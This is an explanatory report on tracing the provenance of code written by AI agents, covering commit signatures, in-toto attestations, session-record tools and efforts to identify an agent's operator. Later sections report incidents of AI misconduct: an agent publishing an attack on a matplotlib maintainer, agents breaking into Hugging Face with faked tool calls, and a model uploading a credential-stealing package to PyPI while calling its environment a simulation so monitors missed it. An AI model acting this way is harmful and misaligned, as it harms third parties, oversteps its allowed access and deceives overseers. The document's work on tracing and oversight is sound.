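Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, offers a way to avoid keeping a private key for years. Its Git tool, gitsign, works as follows:

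1. Gitsign creates a temporary pair of keys on Ana's computer.
2. A browser window opens, and Ana logs in with GitHub, Google or Microsoft. The login service returns a token that confirms her identity.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate linking her email address to the temporary public key.
4. Gitsign signs the commit with the temporary private key and stores the signature and certificate in the commit.
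5. Rekor, a public log, records the certificate and a hash of the commit's ID.

The certificate soon expires, so later readers need the log entry to confirm that Ana signed while the certificate was valid. In Sigstore's *Gitsign* example, the verification command prints the signer's email address and confirms that the log entry is valid.

This way, Ana doesn't have to protect or replace a key, but she needs an internet connection to sign, and the public log may reveal her email address. GitHub will also show her gitsign commits as unverified, according to Sigstore's *Gitsign FAQ*. GitHub accepts certificates only from authorities on a standard list that web browsers also use, and Sigstore isn't on it.

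### Rebasing, squashing and the platform's own key

Rebasing a branch replays its commits on top of a newer version of the project. Each commit gets a new parent, so its text changes and the old signature no longer matches. Ana can sign the new commits if she rebases on her own computer, but if Tom uses GitHub's "Rebase and merge" button, they have no signature. GitHub doesn't have Ana's private key, and it won't sign with its own because it didn't really create the changes.

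GitHub signs commits that people make through its website, including merges and squash merges. When Tom squash-merges Ana's commits there, the new commit lists Ana as author and GitHub as committer, and it carries GitHub's signature, so it is marked "Verified" even if Ana signed nothing.

Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, extracted the signatures from 5.87 billion commits in World of Code and found GitHub's key on commits by 30.4 million differently named authors. A signature from this key shows that the commit passed through GitHub's website under somebody's login. Shittu and colleagues point out that someone with a stolen login can get the same badge.

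GitLab has proposed a similar global key for commits made through the GitLab.com website, also because it has no access to users' private keys.

### How agents sign

When Copilot's cloud agent began signing its commits, GitHub said the badge gives confidence that the agent made them and that nobody had tampered with them. GitHub didn't specify in the announcement who holds the signing key. According to GitHub's documentation, bots and registered applications get a badge only if they authenticate as themselves and don't supply custom author or committer details. An application therefore can't use this route to get a badge on a commit that names someone else as the author.

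A "Verified" badge next to Copilot's name doesn't prove that Copilot made the commit. Under GitHub's default rules, Tom could write a commit, name Copilot as its author and sign it with his own key, and GitHub would mark the commit "Verified", so a reader has to check who signed it. Even a genuine Copilot signature doesn't show where the code came from, since Ana could paste in her own fix and ask the agent to commit it.

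GitLab divides the author and committer names differently. According to *Composite Identity*, in GitLab's developer documentation, when a person starts an agent that pushes commits through Git, the agent's account is the author and the person is the committer. GitLab can bar a change's committers from approving it, so this arrangement can prevent people from approving work they gave to an agent. If no person started the agent, its account is both author and committer.

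The page gives no rule for signing those pushed commits. When GitLab signs a commit made through its website or programming interface, it may replace the person's name in the committer field with its own identity. GitLab's separate page for users, *Composite identity*, says none of this applies to its chat agent in code editors.

An agent that runs in an automated pipeline can sign commits with gitsign. According to the security company Chainguard, automated tools can sign under their own identity, without a stored key. On GitHub Actions, the certificate includes details such as the repository and branch. These details can identify the pipeline that produced the commit, but not the model that wrote the code.

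On a developer's own machine, the agent can often use the developer's key. Git has a setting that signs every commit automatically, whether Ana or an agent runs the commit command. If the key is unlocked, the agent's commit gets Ana's signature and, on GitHub, her badge. Holtgrave and colleagues analysed 55 pieces of online security advice, and 19 recommended automatic signing. Automatic signing is sensible protection against impersonation, but it also means that many careful developers will sign their agents' commits without taking any extra step.

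Gitsign's browser login is more of an obstacle, although an optional cache can keep the temporary key available for several commits. An agent without access to a key can't sign a commit, but it may be able to turn signing off for that commit.

Ana could instead give the agent a separate key. GitHub lets users register multiple SSH signing keys, so she could reserve one for her agent and tell Tom which it is. But both keys produce the same badge under her account, and the agent could sign with her key if it has access to both.

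### Keys that require a touch

Some developers keep the private key on a small device that plugs into the computer. The key never leaves the device, and the owner can set it to require a touch before each signature. An agent can then prepare a commit and request a signature, but the device won't sign until someone touches it.

This helps protect against an agent, or malware, that signs while nobody is there. Shittu and colleagues suggest hardware-backed credentials, among other measures, to make signing easier and safer.

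But a touch is weak evidence of review. These devices usually have no screen, so they can't show Ana what she is approving. If her agent makes 20 commits in an afternoon, she may touch the device 20 times without reading any of them. Some devices can also be set to make several signatures within a few seconds of one touch. At most, a touch shows that a person was present and allowed the signature, and GitHub's badge doesn't show whether the key required a touch.

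### How many developers sign

Four studies have measured how common signatures are. The last column leaves out commits made through GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically.

| Study | Commits examined | Signed | Signed outside the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus | 5.87 billion in public repositories | 18% | Not measured |
| Shittu and colleagues | 16.1 million by 71,694 developers | 24% | 5.2% |
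| Holtgrave and colleagues | 25.9 million in 50,328 widely used projects | 16% | 5.0% |
| Sharma and Kancherla | 869,437 in 60 popular projects | 33% | 9.7% |

Sharma and Kancherla counted only valid signatures and excluded bots from the last column. Their figures ranged from 2.6% for machine learning projects to 28.4% for security projects.

An even smaller share of people sign with their own keys. Mockus found that half of all authors had a commit signed by a platform, but only 0.74% had one signed with a personal key. Among the developers in Shittu and colleagues' sample who had committed outside the website, about 6% had ever signed one of those commits, and only 265 had signed all of them.

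Because so few commits are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence for or against an agent's involvement. It would stand out only if the supposed author normally signed every commit.

The reasons for not signing are less certain than the rates. Sharma and Kancherla suggest that developers may not know about signing, may find the setup too technical, or may struggle to manage keys on several computers. They did not interview developers to test these explanations. Shittu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers underestimate the risk of impersonation, but they don't think education would solve the problem.

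Shittu and colleagues argue that experience doesn't seem to help developers keep signing. Of the developers who had signed with their own keys, 42% had since made unsigned commits and never signed again. By another measure, which gives lower figures overall, the proportion was about 30% for accounts more than five years old and below 16% for those less than a year old. Developers who signed every commit had made a median of 11 commits, compared with 308 for the rest. Shittu and colleagues conclude that signing becomes harder to keep up as people work on more projects and machines.

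That is plausible, but the case is weaker than the figures make it look. Older accounts have had more time to stop signing, and a perfect record is much easier to keep over 11 commits than over 308. Requiring signatures may work better than encouraging them. Shittu and colleagues cite a study of package registries (services that distribute finished software) in which mandatory policies increased signing the most.

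### Whose key, and whose work?

Even a personal key may not identify one person. Mockus found 86,929 keys that had each signed under exactly two author names. For 23,156 of them, the two identities shared no name or distinctive part of an email address. Mockus takes these keys to be shared by two people, although one person using an unrelated pseudonym would look the same. A key's owner can also be hard to identify. Mockus searched a public key server for 398 randomly chosen personal keys and found 78, of which 39 listed an email address that matched the commit's author.

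If Ana's signature is valid, someone or something with access to her private key signed that exact commit, and nobody has changed it since. The signature also covers the commit's trailers, so Tom can't delete "Co-Authored-By: Claude" and keep her signature valid. He can still drop the line by squashing the commit into a new one. Ana's signature would also be valid if she included a false trailer or left the trailer out.

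A signature can provide good evidence that an agent's account, such as Copilot's, made a commit, but it can't show that a person wrote one. Ana's signature connects a commit to her key, which the agent on her laptop may also be able to use. To learn how she made the change, Tom would need a separate signed statement about the process, called an attestation.

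## Attestations and session records

Unlike Ana's commit signature, an attestation can record which program edited the files, which model it used and who approved the result. Software can read it, and someone other than Ana can issue it.

### The in-toto format

Most software attestations use a format from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps by which software is produced. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields:

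- "_type" gives the version of the format.
- "subject" lists the items that the statement is about, each with a digest, which is a hash of its contents.
- "predicateType" gives the kind of claim, such as a build record or a vulnerability scan.
- "predicate" contains the claim itself.

The encoded statement goes inside an envelope with a label for its format and one or more signatures, according to the documentation for DevGuard, a software security tool.

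Anyone can define a new kind of claim. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose one for agents' work. They work at JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and distributing software, and they describe a design without reporting results from its use. For Ana's leap-year fix, a shortened statement in their format might look like this:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
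  "subject": [{
    "name": "leap-year fix",
    "digest": {"gitCommit": "7d20...", "gitTree": "9c1e..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "agentic-process v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "processType": "code-development",
    "providers": [{
      "harness": {"name": "claude-code"},
      "languageModels": [{"resolved": "claude-sonnet-5"}]
    }],
    "sessionsLogs": [{
      "uri": "logs/session-1.json",
      "digest": {"sha256": "7c3a..."}
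    }],
    "result": "COMPLETED",
    "owner": "ana@example.org",
    "reviewers": ["ana@example.org"]
  }
}
```

The "harness" is the program that runs the model and gives it tools. The session log contains Ana's prompts, the agent's replies and every tool it used, with the results. Because the statement includes the log's digest, any later edit to the log causes a mismatch. If someone has to delete the log, perhaps because it contains personal data, the signed statement remains.

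Before merging, Tom's project could check the statement automatically:

1. Check the signature against a list of signers the project accepts.
2. Check that the statement makes the right kind of claim.
3. Compare the digest in "subject" with the commit that Tom is about to merge.
4. Download the session log and check its digest.
5. Compare the fields with the project's rules, such as a list of permitted models.

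Kainan and Hershman would block the merge if a check fails or there is no statement. On GitHub, the check must report a failure when the statement is missing, because GitHub treats a skipped check as passed.

Claims that pass every check can still be false. In Kainan and Hershman's example of a developer working with an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. Listing Ana under "reviewers" doesn't prove that she read the fix.

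As with commit signatures, rebasing and squashing break the match if the statement identifies only the old commit. A second digest can help, because in-toto treats two sets of digests as matching if they have any one digest in common. The example includes "gitTree", the hash of all the project's files. Editing even one line changes this hash, but if Tom squashes Ana's branch without editing it, and the main branch hasn't changed since she started, the hash stays the same and the statement still matches.

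Kainan and Hershman avoid the problem by issuing the statement only after the commit is on the main branch. This suits a company that controls both the agent and the repository, but it is harder in open source, where the session record may be on an unknown contributor's laptop.

The tool Patchwork produces an in-toto statement for each commit an agent makes. It saves the statement on the developer's computer and attaches a copy to the commit as a Git note, a piece of text stored separately from the commit. The feature was off by default in version 0.6.9 while the format was still changing. OpenFab, described by the TODO Group (2026), combines in-toto with other signing tools. It can require several people to approve a change, so that nobody merges their own work, and it adds the approvals to the record.

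### What SLSA and package registries record

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security levels for producing software. Its build track covers the step that turns source code into a package. Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, level 2 requires a signed record from a hosted build service, and level 3 requires that the service be hardened against tampering during the build. The record, called provenance, covers the builder, the instructions and parameters, and the digests of the package's dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

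npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, can show provenance for the packages they distribute. If Tom releases the calendar library through an automated workflow on GitHub, the provenance identifies his repository, the workflow and the commit it started from. This helps users detect a package that a thief built elsewhere and uploaded with Tom's password. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a similar check for the software of AI agents themselves, which compares the signer's identity with the expected repository and workflow.

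The provenance would be the same whether Ana or Claude Code wrote the leap-year fix. The only part of it that helps identify the author is the commit ID, which a reader can use to find the commit and check for a trailer or another attestation.

SLSA's source track is more relevant, because it covers how changes enter a repository. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

| Level | Main requirement |
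|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control |
| 2 | The platform preserves the history and issues provenance for each new revision |
| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the project's own rules on protected branches |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch |

The provenance records who made a change, when they made it and which rules applied. "Who" means the identity that the platform authenticated, so if an agent uses a developer's login, the provenance will name the developer. SLSA leaves the detailed format to each platform.

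SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, and Level 4 accepts either a trusted uploader and a different trusted reviewer, or two trusted reviewers. Read literally, this means a pull request from Copilot's own account needs two human reviewers. If Ana runs Claude Code on her laptop and submits the same fix herself, she counts as the uploader and only Tom has to review it, even though this hides the agent's involvement.

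SLSA allows a project to permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review and gives Dependabot as an example. The definition requires that no one acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code. That protects against someone altering the program, but a coding agent also acts on prompts and on text it reads in the repository.

gittuf, an open-source security tool for Git, offers another way to enforce such rules. SLSA mentions it as a means of managing contributors' public keys and applying policies to branches and tags, so a project does not have to rely only on GitHub's or GitLab's settings. It has the same weakness as commit signatures, since an agent that can use Ana's key passes as Ana.

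*EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) points out that in-toto and SLSA record who performed each build or release step, but not the detailed history of AI-assisted editing. A tool has to record that history while the agent works.

### Session links and Agent Trace

The simplest record is a link to the agent's session, like the one in Copilot's trailers. Ghaleb lists similar links among Devin's marks. A link applies to the whole commit or pull request, so it can't show which lines the agent wrote. If the agent signs the commit, the signature covers the link but not the page it leads to, which the provider could change or delete.

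Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), published in January as a proposal for comment, defines a format for recording authorship line by line. Each record lists files and, for each file, the ranges of lines that came from each conversation. A range can be labelled "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", and the record can include the model's name and a link to the conversation. The only required fields are the format's version, an ID, a time and the list of files. A valid record can therefore mark lines 1 to 50 as written by an AI without identifying the model, the tool or the commit.

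The format has no field for a signature. It also leaves tool builders to decide how to store records and handle rebases and merges. To find out who wrote a line in the current version of a file, the reader uses Git's blame command to find the last commit that changed the line, then looks up the record for that commit. A record can include a hash of the lines so that a tool can find them after they move. The hash in Cursor's examples, murmur3, is designed for speed and offers little protection against deliberate forgery.

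Adoption appears to be early. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) placed the format in its "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams. Independent developers have built tools for it, including one for Claude Code described in Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*. Another proposal, a draft standard by Birkholz and Heldt (2026), combines records of which code an agent wrote with a record of the conversation.

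### Git AI and Tracybot

Git AI is a more established tool. OpenAI hired its founders in September 2026, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), and the project is now part of OpenAI. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* shows about 2,900 GitHub stars and lists ten supported agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot.

Git AI relies on agents to report which lines they write, rather than trying to detect AI-written code. Each time an agent uses a tool to change a file, it runs a small command that compares the file with its previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. When Ana commits, Git AI combines these marks into a Git note. For the leap-year fix, the note might assign lines 14 to 19 of one file and lines 1 to 12 of the test file to a single session. The note also records the agent, the model and Ana's name, and links to the conversation,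 which is stored outside the repository.

A rebase or squash would normally leave the note attached to the old commit, so Git AI writes new notes. According to Git AI's account of version 1.0, after a rebase the tool goes through the new commits in order and matches their lines to the old ones, even if someone changed the code while resolving a conflict. For a squash, it merges the notes from all the original commits. Known gaps include renaming files with Git's own command.

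Merging on a website is harder because Tom's click on GitHub doesn't run anything on Ana's laptop, so an automated job in the project has to transfer the notes. The Git AI (2026) changelog for June lists support for transferring them from forks, the personal copies of a repository that outside contributors usually work from. It also lists a fix that keeps notes on the right commits after a squash merge.

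*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps more of the conversation. It groups the prompt that triggered a code change with the planning before it, because the final prompt may be only "go ahead". A developer can click on a line to read the full prompts and replies behind it. The tool saves hidden snapshots before and after each of the agent's edits and links them to the commit with a Git note. After an amendment or rebase, it attaches a new note to the new commit.

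Tracybot also determines whether an edited line still counts as the agent's. It compares the old and new versions using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share. It attributes the line to the agent if the score is above 0.75 and to the developer if it is below.

The rule can be harsh on very short changes. Suppose the agent wrote "if month == 2 and day == 29:" and Ana shortens "day" to "d". Counting each word, number and symbol separately, the new line keeps 8 of 9 single items, 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 triples and 2 of 6 runs of four. Standard BLEU takes the geometric mean:

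$$\left(\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{6}{8}\cdot\frac{4}{7}\cdot\frac{2}{6}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.60$$

On this calculation the line would become Ana's after one renamed variable. In a longer block, the same edit would hardly affect the score.

| Record | Level of detail | Who writes it | Signed | After a rebase or squash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session link | Commit or pull request | The agent | Only as part of a signed commit | Survives if the text does |
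| Agent Trace | Lines | Any tool that uses the format | No signature field | Depends on the tool |
| Git AI | Lines | A program that the agent calls, usually on the developer's machine | Documentation describes no signature | Rewrites its notes, with some gaps |
| Tracybot | Lines, with prompts and replies | A program on the developer's machine | No | New note after a local rebase |
| Patchwork | Commit | A program on the developer's machine | Yes | Original statement names the old commit |

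Git notes are also separate from the commit, so anyone with permission to push them can change or remove them without altering the commit's ID or breaking its signature. Git doesn't download them by default, either. Another tool, agentdiff, also records line ranges, models and parts of prompts, but it signs its records, which at least makes tampering detectable.

### How accurate the records are

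A tool that records an agent's edits as they happen should identify agent-written code far more accurately than one that infers authorship from style, but the evidence so far is mostly bug reports and opinions.

According to Git AI's release notes, Copilot, Codex and Cursor changed the names or formats of their editing tools. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI's developers added support for it. The notes also mention records lost under heavy load. The developers now run randomised sequences of Git operations to find such errors.

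Albu and colleagues showed 24 people screenshots of five situations. In four of the five, more than 83% agreed with how Tracybot had attributed the code. The participants didn't use the tool, and 19 of them had at most two years of professional experience. The result suggests that people find the attribution rule reasonable, but it gives no error rate. Participants objected to attributing code to either a human or an agent when both had written it.

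How these tools label code of unknown origin matters more for provenance. Tracybot attributes every line without an agent's record to a human, and Git AI treats edits between an agent's runs as human-written. If a developer copies in a function from a chatbot in the browser, both tools will credit the developer with it. Agent Trace's "unknown" category can avoid this misattribution, provided that tools use it.

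### Whom the verifier has to trust

Suppose Copilot's cloud agent makes the leap-year fix and GitHub keeps the session log. GitHub runs the agent, so it can record every step, and Ana can't easily interfere. Tom has to trust GitHub to record the session correctly and keep the log available, because he can't independently check that the log is complete.

If Claude Code makes the fix on Ana's laptop, the record depends on Ana. She can switch the recorder off, use an agent it doesn't support, edit the note before pushing it, or invent a session. Signing the record with her own key would not prevent any of this.

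The agent may also be able to interfere with the log, so Kainan and Hershman want the log and signing key kept where the agent's tools can't reach them. They cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Keeping the log and key out of reach is hard on a developer's laptop, where the agent often has the same permissions as its user.

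An agent's summary of its own session is a poor substitute for the log. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that linked session logs to its development records, and reports that AI-written summaries left out or obscured important decisions. The paper suggests instructing the agent to preserve the main prompts and decisions.

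### Why a missing record proves little

A trustworthy attestation can show that an agent made a change, but there is no equivalent way to show that an agent had no part in one, because that would require a record of everything Ana did. She could sign an in-toto statement containing "no AI used", since the format accepts any claim, but Tom would still have only her word for it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) makes the related point that a signed attestation should not automatically count as proof of human authority.

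The more agent commits have records, the more Tom can infer from a missing one. Suppose agents made 500 of a project's 1,000 commits. If 90% of the agent commits have records, the other 50 make up about 9% of the 550 commits without records. If only 20% have records, the other 400 make up about 44% of the 900 commits without records.

A company can get records for nearly all of its agent commits by installing a recorder on every employee's computer, which Git AI supports. An open-source project can't do this for its contributors, and it usually doesn't know what share of agent commits have records. Anyone hiding their use of an agent will also make sure there is no record.

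Public session records are still scarce. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined SWE-chat, a dataset that links recorded sessions to commits in 205 repositories. The median repository had eight sessions, and 57.1% had no commits attributed to AI. People probably did not write everything else in those repositories by hand.

To prove that no agent was involved, Ana would have to work in a controlled environment. Her computer would have to run only approved software, and something would have to verify this at startup. A similar check is planned in SLSA's build environment track for machines that build packages. The project would also need a record of her network traffic and of every edit, including pasted text. She could still read the fix off her phone and type it in, so someone would have to watch the room, as in a supervised exam. Even then, she could have asked an agent the day before.

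Such recordings could capture passwords, private messages and confidential work for an employer. Git AI advertises that it uses no file watchers or keyloggers, but proving that no AI was used would require very similar tools. Some participants in the Tracybot study worried that companies could misuse its records to monitor developers, even though Tracybot records only work done with an agent.

Many people would also be unable or unwilling to take part. Volunteers use their own computers, some of them old or shared, and some contribute under pseudonyms. A blind developer may need a screen reader that isn't on the approved list. A firm writing a small amount of highly sensitive code might accept these drawbacks, but for an ordinary volunteer project they would outweigh any likely benefit.

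### What the records are still good for

A partial record is enough for many uses of provenance. An auditor, for example, may only need to know how a particular change came about and who was responsible for it. The scientific software project with the linked logs follows NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities, which requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. The project treats the person directing the agent as the author, so someone else must review the change. The session log gives that reviewer something to check besides the finished code.

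Agent Trace deliberately doesn't track copyright or legal ownership. But if a licensing problem later forced a project to replace code from a particular model, the project could use line-level records to start locating that code.

These records may be most useful for recalls. Suppose a project learns that a plug-in connecting agents to outside tools had been inserting vulnerable code for a month. With Kainan and Hershman's design, the project can search the session logs for the plug-in's name, then use the statements that cite those logs to list the affected commits. The records won't show that the plug-in was compromised, but once somebody discovers it, the list can save days of searching. It will include only commits from recorded sessions, so Tom would still have to examine other changes from that month, including those that appear to be human work.

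## Tracing an agent to the person or company behind it

Suppose an account called "lobster-fixer" opens a pull request on the calendar library, and a trailer names the agent that wrote it. Tom still doesn't know whom to ask about the code or who is responsible if it is malicious. Only the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, can answer for it, and Tom may not be able to find the operator's name.

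### From the commit to the operator

Several parties hold records that could lead to the operator, and Tom can read very few of them.

| Link | What the record can show | Who holds it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Names, trailers and any signature | Everyone with a copy of the repository | Anyone, if the project is public |
| Account | Email address, login times and IP addresses | GitHub | The account holder; others through a legal demand |
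| Token or installed application | Which credential the agent used | GitHub | The account holder, in part; an organisation's owners, for its own repositories |
| Operator | Prompts, settings and session logs | The operator, sometimes on a rented server | Anyone the operator chooses; others through a legal demand |
| Model provider | Customer account, payment details and, for a time, prompts and replies | A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI | The customer, in part; others through a legal demand |

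Organisations on GitHub have an audit log of activity in their repositories. According to GitHub's documentation, the log keeps most events for 180 days but Git events, such as pushes, for only seven, so an investigator who starts a month after the activity will no longer find its Git events there.

Outsiders usually have to go through a court to learn who is behind an account. In 2023 Twitter obtained a subpoena requiring GitHub to identify the user who had published parts of Twitter's source code. The same year, the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, disclosed that the US Department of Justice had subpoenaed data about five PyPI accounts. A volunteer maintainer who receives a suspicious pull request is unlikely to take legal action to identify its sender.

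The link to the model provider is the weakest. Anthropic knows which customer paid for a request, but a commit doesn't contain a customer number. The company would have to search its logs for text that matches the commit, assuming the logs still exist. If the operator runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer, no provider has a record of the request.

A provider may also recognise a pattern of misuse without knowing who is behind it. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) uses internal designators, which it calls Generative Threat Groups, for actors it has seen abusing AI. Such a label can link several incidents to one actor before that actor is identified.

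### How a platform represents delegation

When an agent contacts GitHub, it presents a token, a long string of characters that works much like a password. GitHub looks up the token to determine which user or application is acting and what it may do.

An application acting as itself gets a token that lasts an hour. GitHub knows who registered the application and which user or organisation installed it, but it doesn't automatically know who gave the agent its task. If the agent is Devin, its maker, Cognition, has that information.

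When an application acts for Ana instead, its token is tied to both Ana and the application, and it allows only what both have permission to do. GitLab's composite identity limits its agents in a similar way. Of the three arrangements, this one gives the platform the clearest record of delegation, because the platform can identify who delegated the work and which program carried it out.

The third arrangement is the easiest to set up. Ana creates a personal access token in her settings and gives it to the agent, or the agent uses the login that Git has already stored on her laptop. GitHub then attributes every request to Ana and can't distinguish the agent's requests from her own.

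Ana can improve on this a little by creating a separate token for the agent. She can restrict the token to the calendar library and cancel it without affecting her own access. She might name it "laptop agent", but Tom can't see that name, and she could also use the token herself.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request proposing a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him for prejudice (Willison, 2026).

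The account was easy to recognise as an agent, but the evidence for this didn't identify its operator. Willison thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated. The profile also had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common joke among users of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents with little supervision.

Shambaugh described the search in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog. He asked for someone to plot when the account had been publicly active on GitHub, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet that showed how. Using fuller data, Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It had published the attack eight hours into that period.

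The Shamblog presents the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. No person works that long without sleep, so a program was almost certainly doing most of the work. But the operator could have sent the agent an instruction at any point, and Shambaugh acknowledged that it was still unclear whether someone had ordered the attack.

Other clues led nowhere:

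- The hours at which the agent was most active seemed to reflect when American users were awake, because it was often replying to them.
- A reader ran a reverse image search on the profile picture and found Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943.
- The agent wrote in a comment that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)" had deployed it, which was its own account name.

Shambaugh then asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. He asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove that they controlled the account without revealing their name.

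Later that month the operator came forward but refused to identify themselves. Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* summarises their post. In the account quoted by The Shamblog, the operator said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When it told them about comments on its pull requests, they said, they usually told it to respond without asking. They denied ordering the attack or reading the agent's post before publication.

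The agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*. Shambaugh pointed out that no single company could therefore see everything it was doing. The operator also deleted the agent's virtual machine and rented server, so nobody can check the operator's story against the internal records.

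The Decoder reports that Shambaugh believes the attack was unplanned. The operator shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The agent was free to edit this file, and the operator couldn't say which model had added or changed some of the lines, including "Don't stand down". If Shambaugh had known the operator's name, he would have known whom to hold responsible, but he might still not have known why the agent attacked him.

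A court could perhaps have identified the operator. GitHub presumably had the IP addresses the agent logged in from. If those belonged to the rented server, the hosting company could have looked up who paid for it, even after the customer had deleted everything on it. But that would have required at least two legal demands, and the server might have been in another country.

### Tracing a malicious package from the inside

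The victim in the matplotlib case tried to trace the agent from outside, whereas Anthropic worked from the inside after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security test. The test was supposed to have no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed and run it.

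PyPI could remove the package without knowing who was behind it. The model had opened the PyPI account itself, so there was no reason for Anthropic's name to be on it.

Anthropic started checking its own tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, to look for similar behaviour. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found the package upload and two other incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

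The report didn't name the security company whose credentials the package had stolen. Several people asked StepSecurity whether it was the victim, because it fit the description and also scans Python packages for malware. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, StepSecurity hadn't been notified but didn't want to rely on that, so it contacted Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not affected.

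Even with complete transcripts, the first search missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent used to find the relevant runs had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered that set in August while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. In its September follow-up, Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

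The company also tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after a run ends. They would have missed the package upload, because Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

Anthropic could trace the upload because it had made the model, was running it, and had kept the transcripts. It also chose to investigate and publish its findings. Few open-source projects could count on any of this when an unknown agent sends them code.

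### Identifiers for agents

An identifier could connect these scattered records. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving one to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use its identifier to look up relevant information. The paper compares this to aviation, where a registration identifies a single Boeing 747 and leads to information about that type of aircraft.

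The distinction between a system and an instance matters because thousands of people may run the same agent at once. Tom can't tell from "Claude Code" in a trailer whose copy sent the pull request. If lobster-fixer had its own identifier, Tom could look up whom to contact after an incident, or how to ask for the agent to be stopped, without necessarily learning the operator's name.

Anyone can copy an identifier that is only text, just as they can copy a trailer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes a more secure design with three signed tokens, one for the user, one for the agent, and one that records what the user has allowed the agent to do. Ana's third token might let her agent open pull requests on the calendar library until Friday. If the agent tried to change another project, that project's platform could check the token and refuse the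 change.

Deciding what counts as the same agent is harder. MJ Rathbun changed models and could rewrite its own personality file, and its operator could have made a hundred copies. Shambaugh calls such agents "ephemeral, editable", and easy to duplicate. An identifier that describes the software could be out of date within hours, but one that identifies whoever is running it would remain useful through all these changes. Who is running the agent is also what a maintainer most needs to know.

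### Standards at the IETF and NIST

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, already has a way to express delegation. Its 2020 standard for exchanging tokens, RFC 8693, distinguishes it from impersonation. A program that impersonates Ana is indistinguishable from her, which is what happens when she hands over her personal token. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity while it uses her rights. The relevant part of the token looks like this:

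```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "calendar-agent" }
}
```

The outer "sub" field identifies the person whose rights the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. If the agent passes the work to a second agent, the token can list the first agent inside the second agent's "act" field. But under the standard, earlier actors are only informational, so a service shouldn't use them to decide whether to allow a request.

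A draft extension to OAuth, the system behind most "Allow this app to access your account" screens, adapts this to AI agents. Ana would see the agent's name when she gave permission, and the resulting token would identify both her and the agent. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, so a draft may never become a standard.

The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on a way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites, so that a site can check which service sent them. This would help GitHub recognise a large company's cloud agent, but the signature would identify the company rather than the customer who gave the agent its task.

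The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify their agents, limit their access and record what they do. The paper outlined a possible project and set no requirements.

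This work mainly suits companies, which can decide how their employees' agents log in. An open-source project receives code from strangers and can't make them use a delegated token. GitHub could require one, but the IETF and NIST standards are voluntary. GitHub would also have to stop accepting personal tokens from agents, which it currently can't distinguish from their users.

### Pseudonyms in open source

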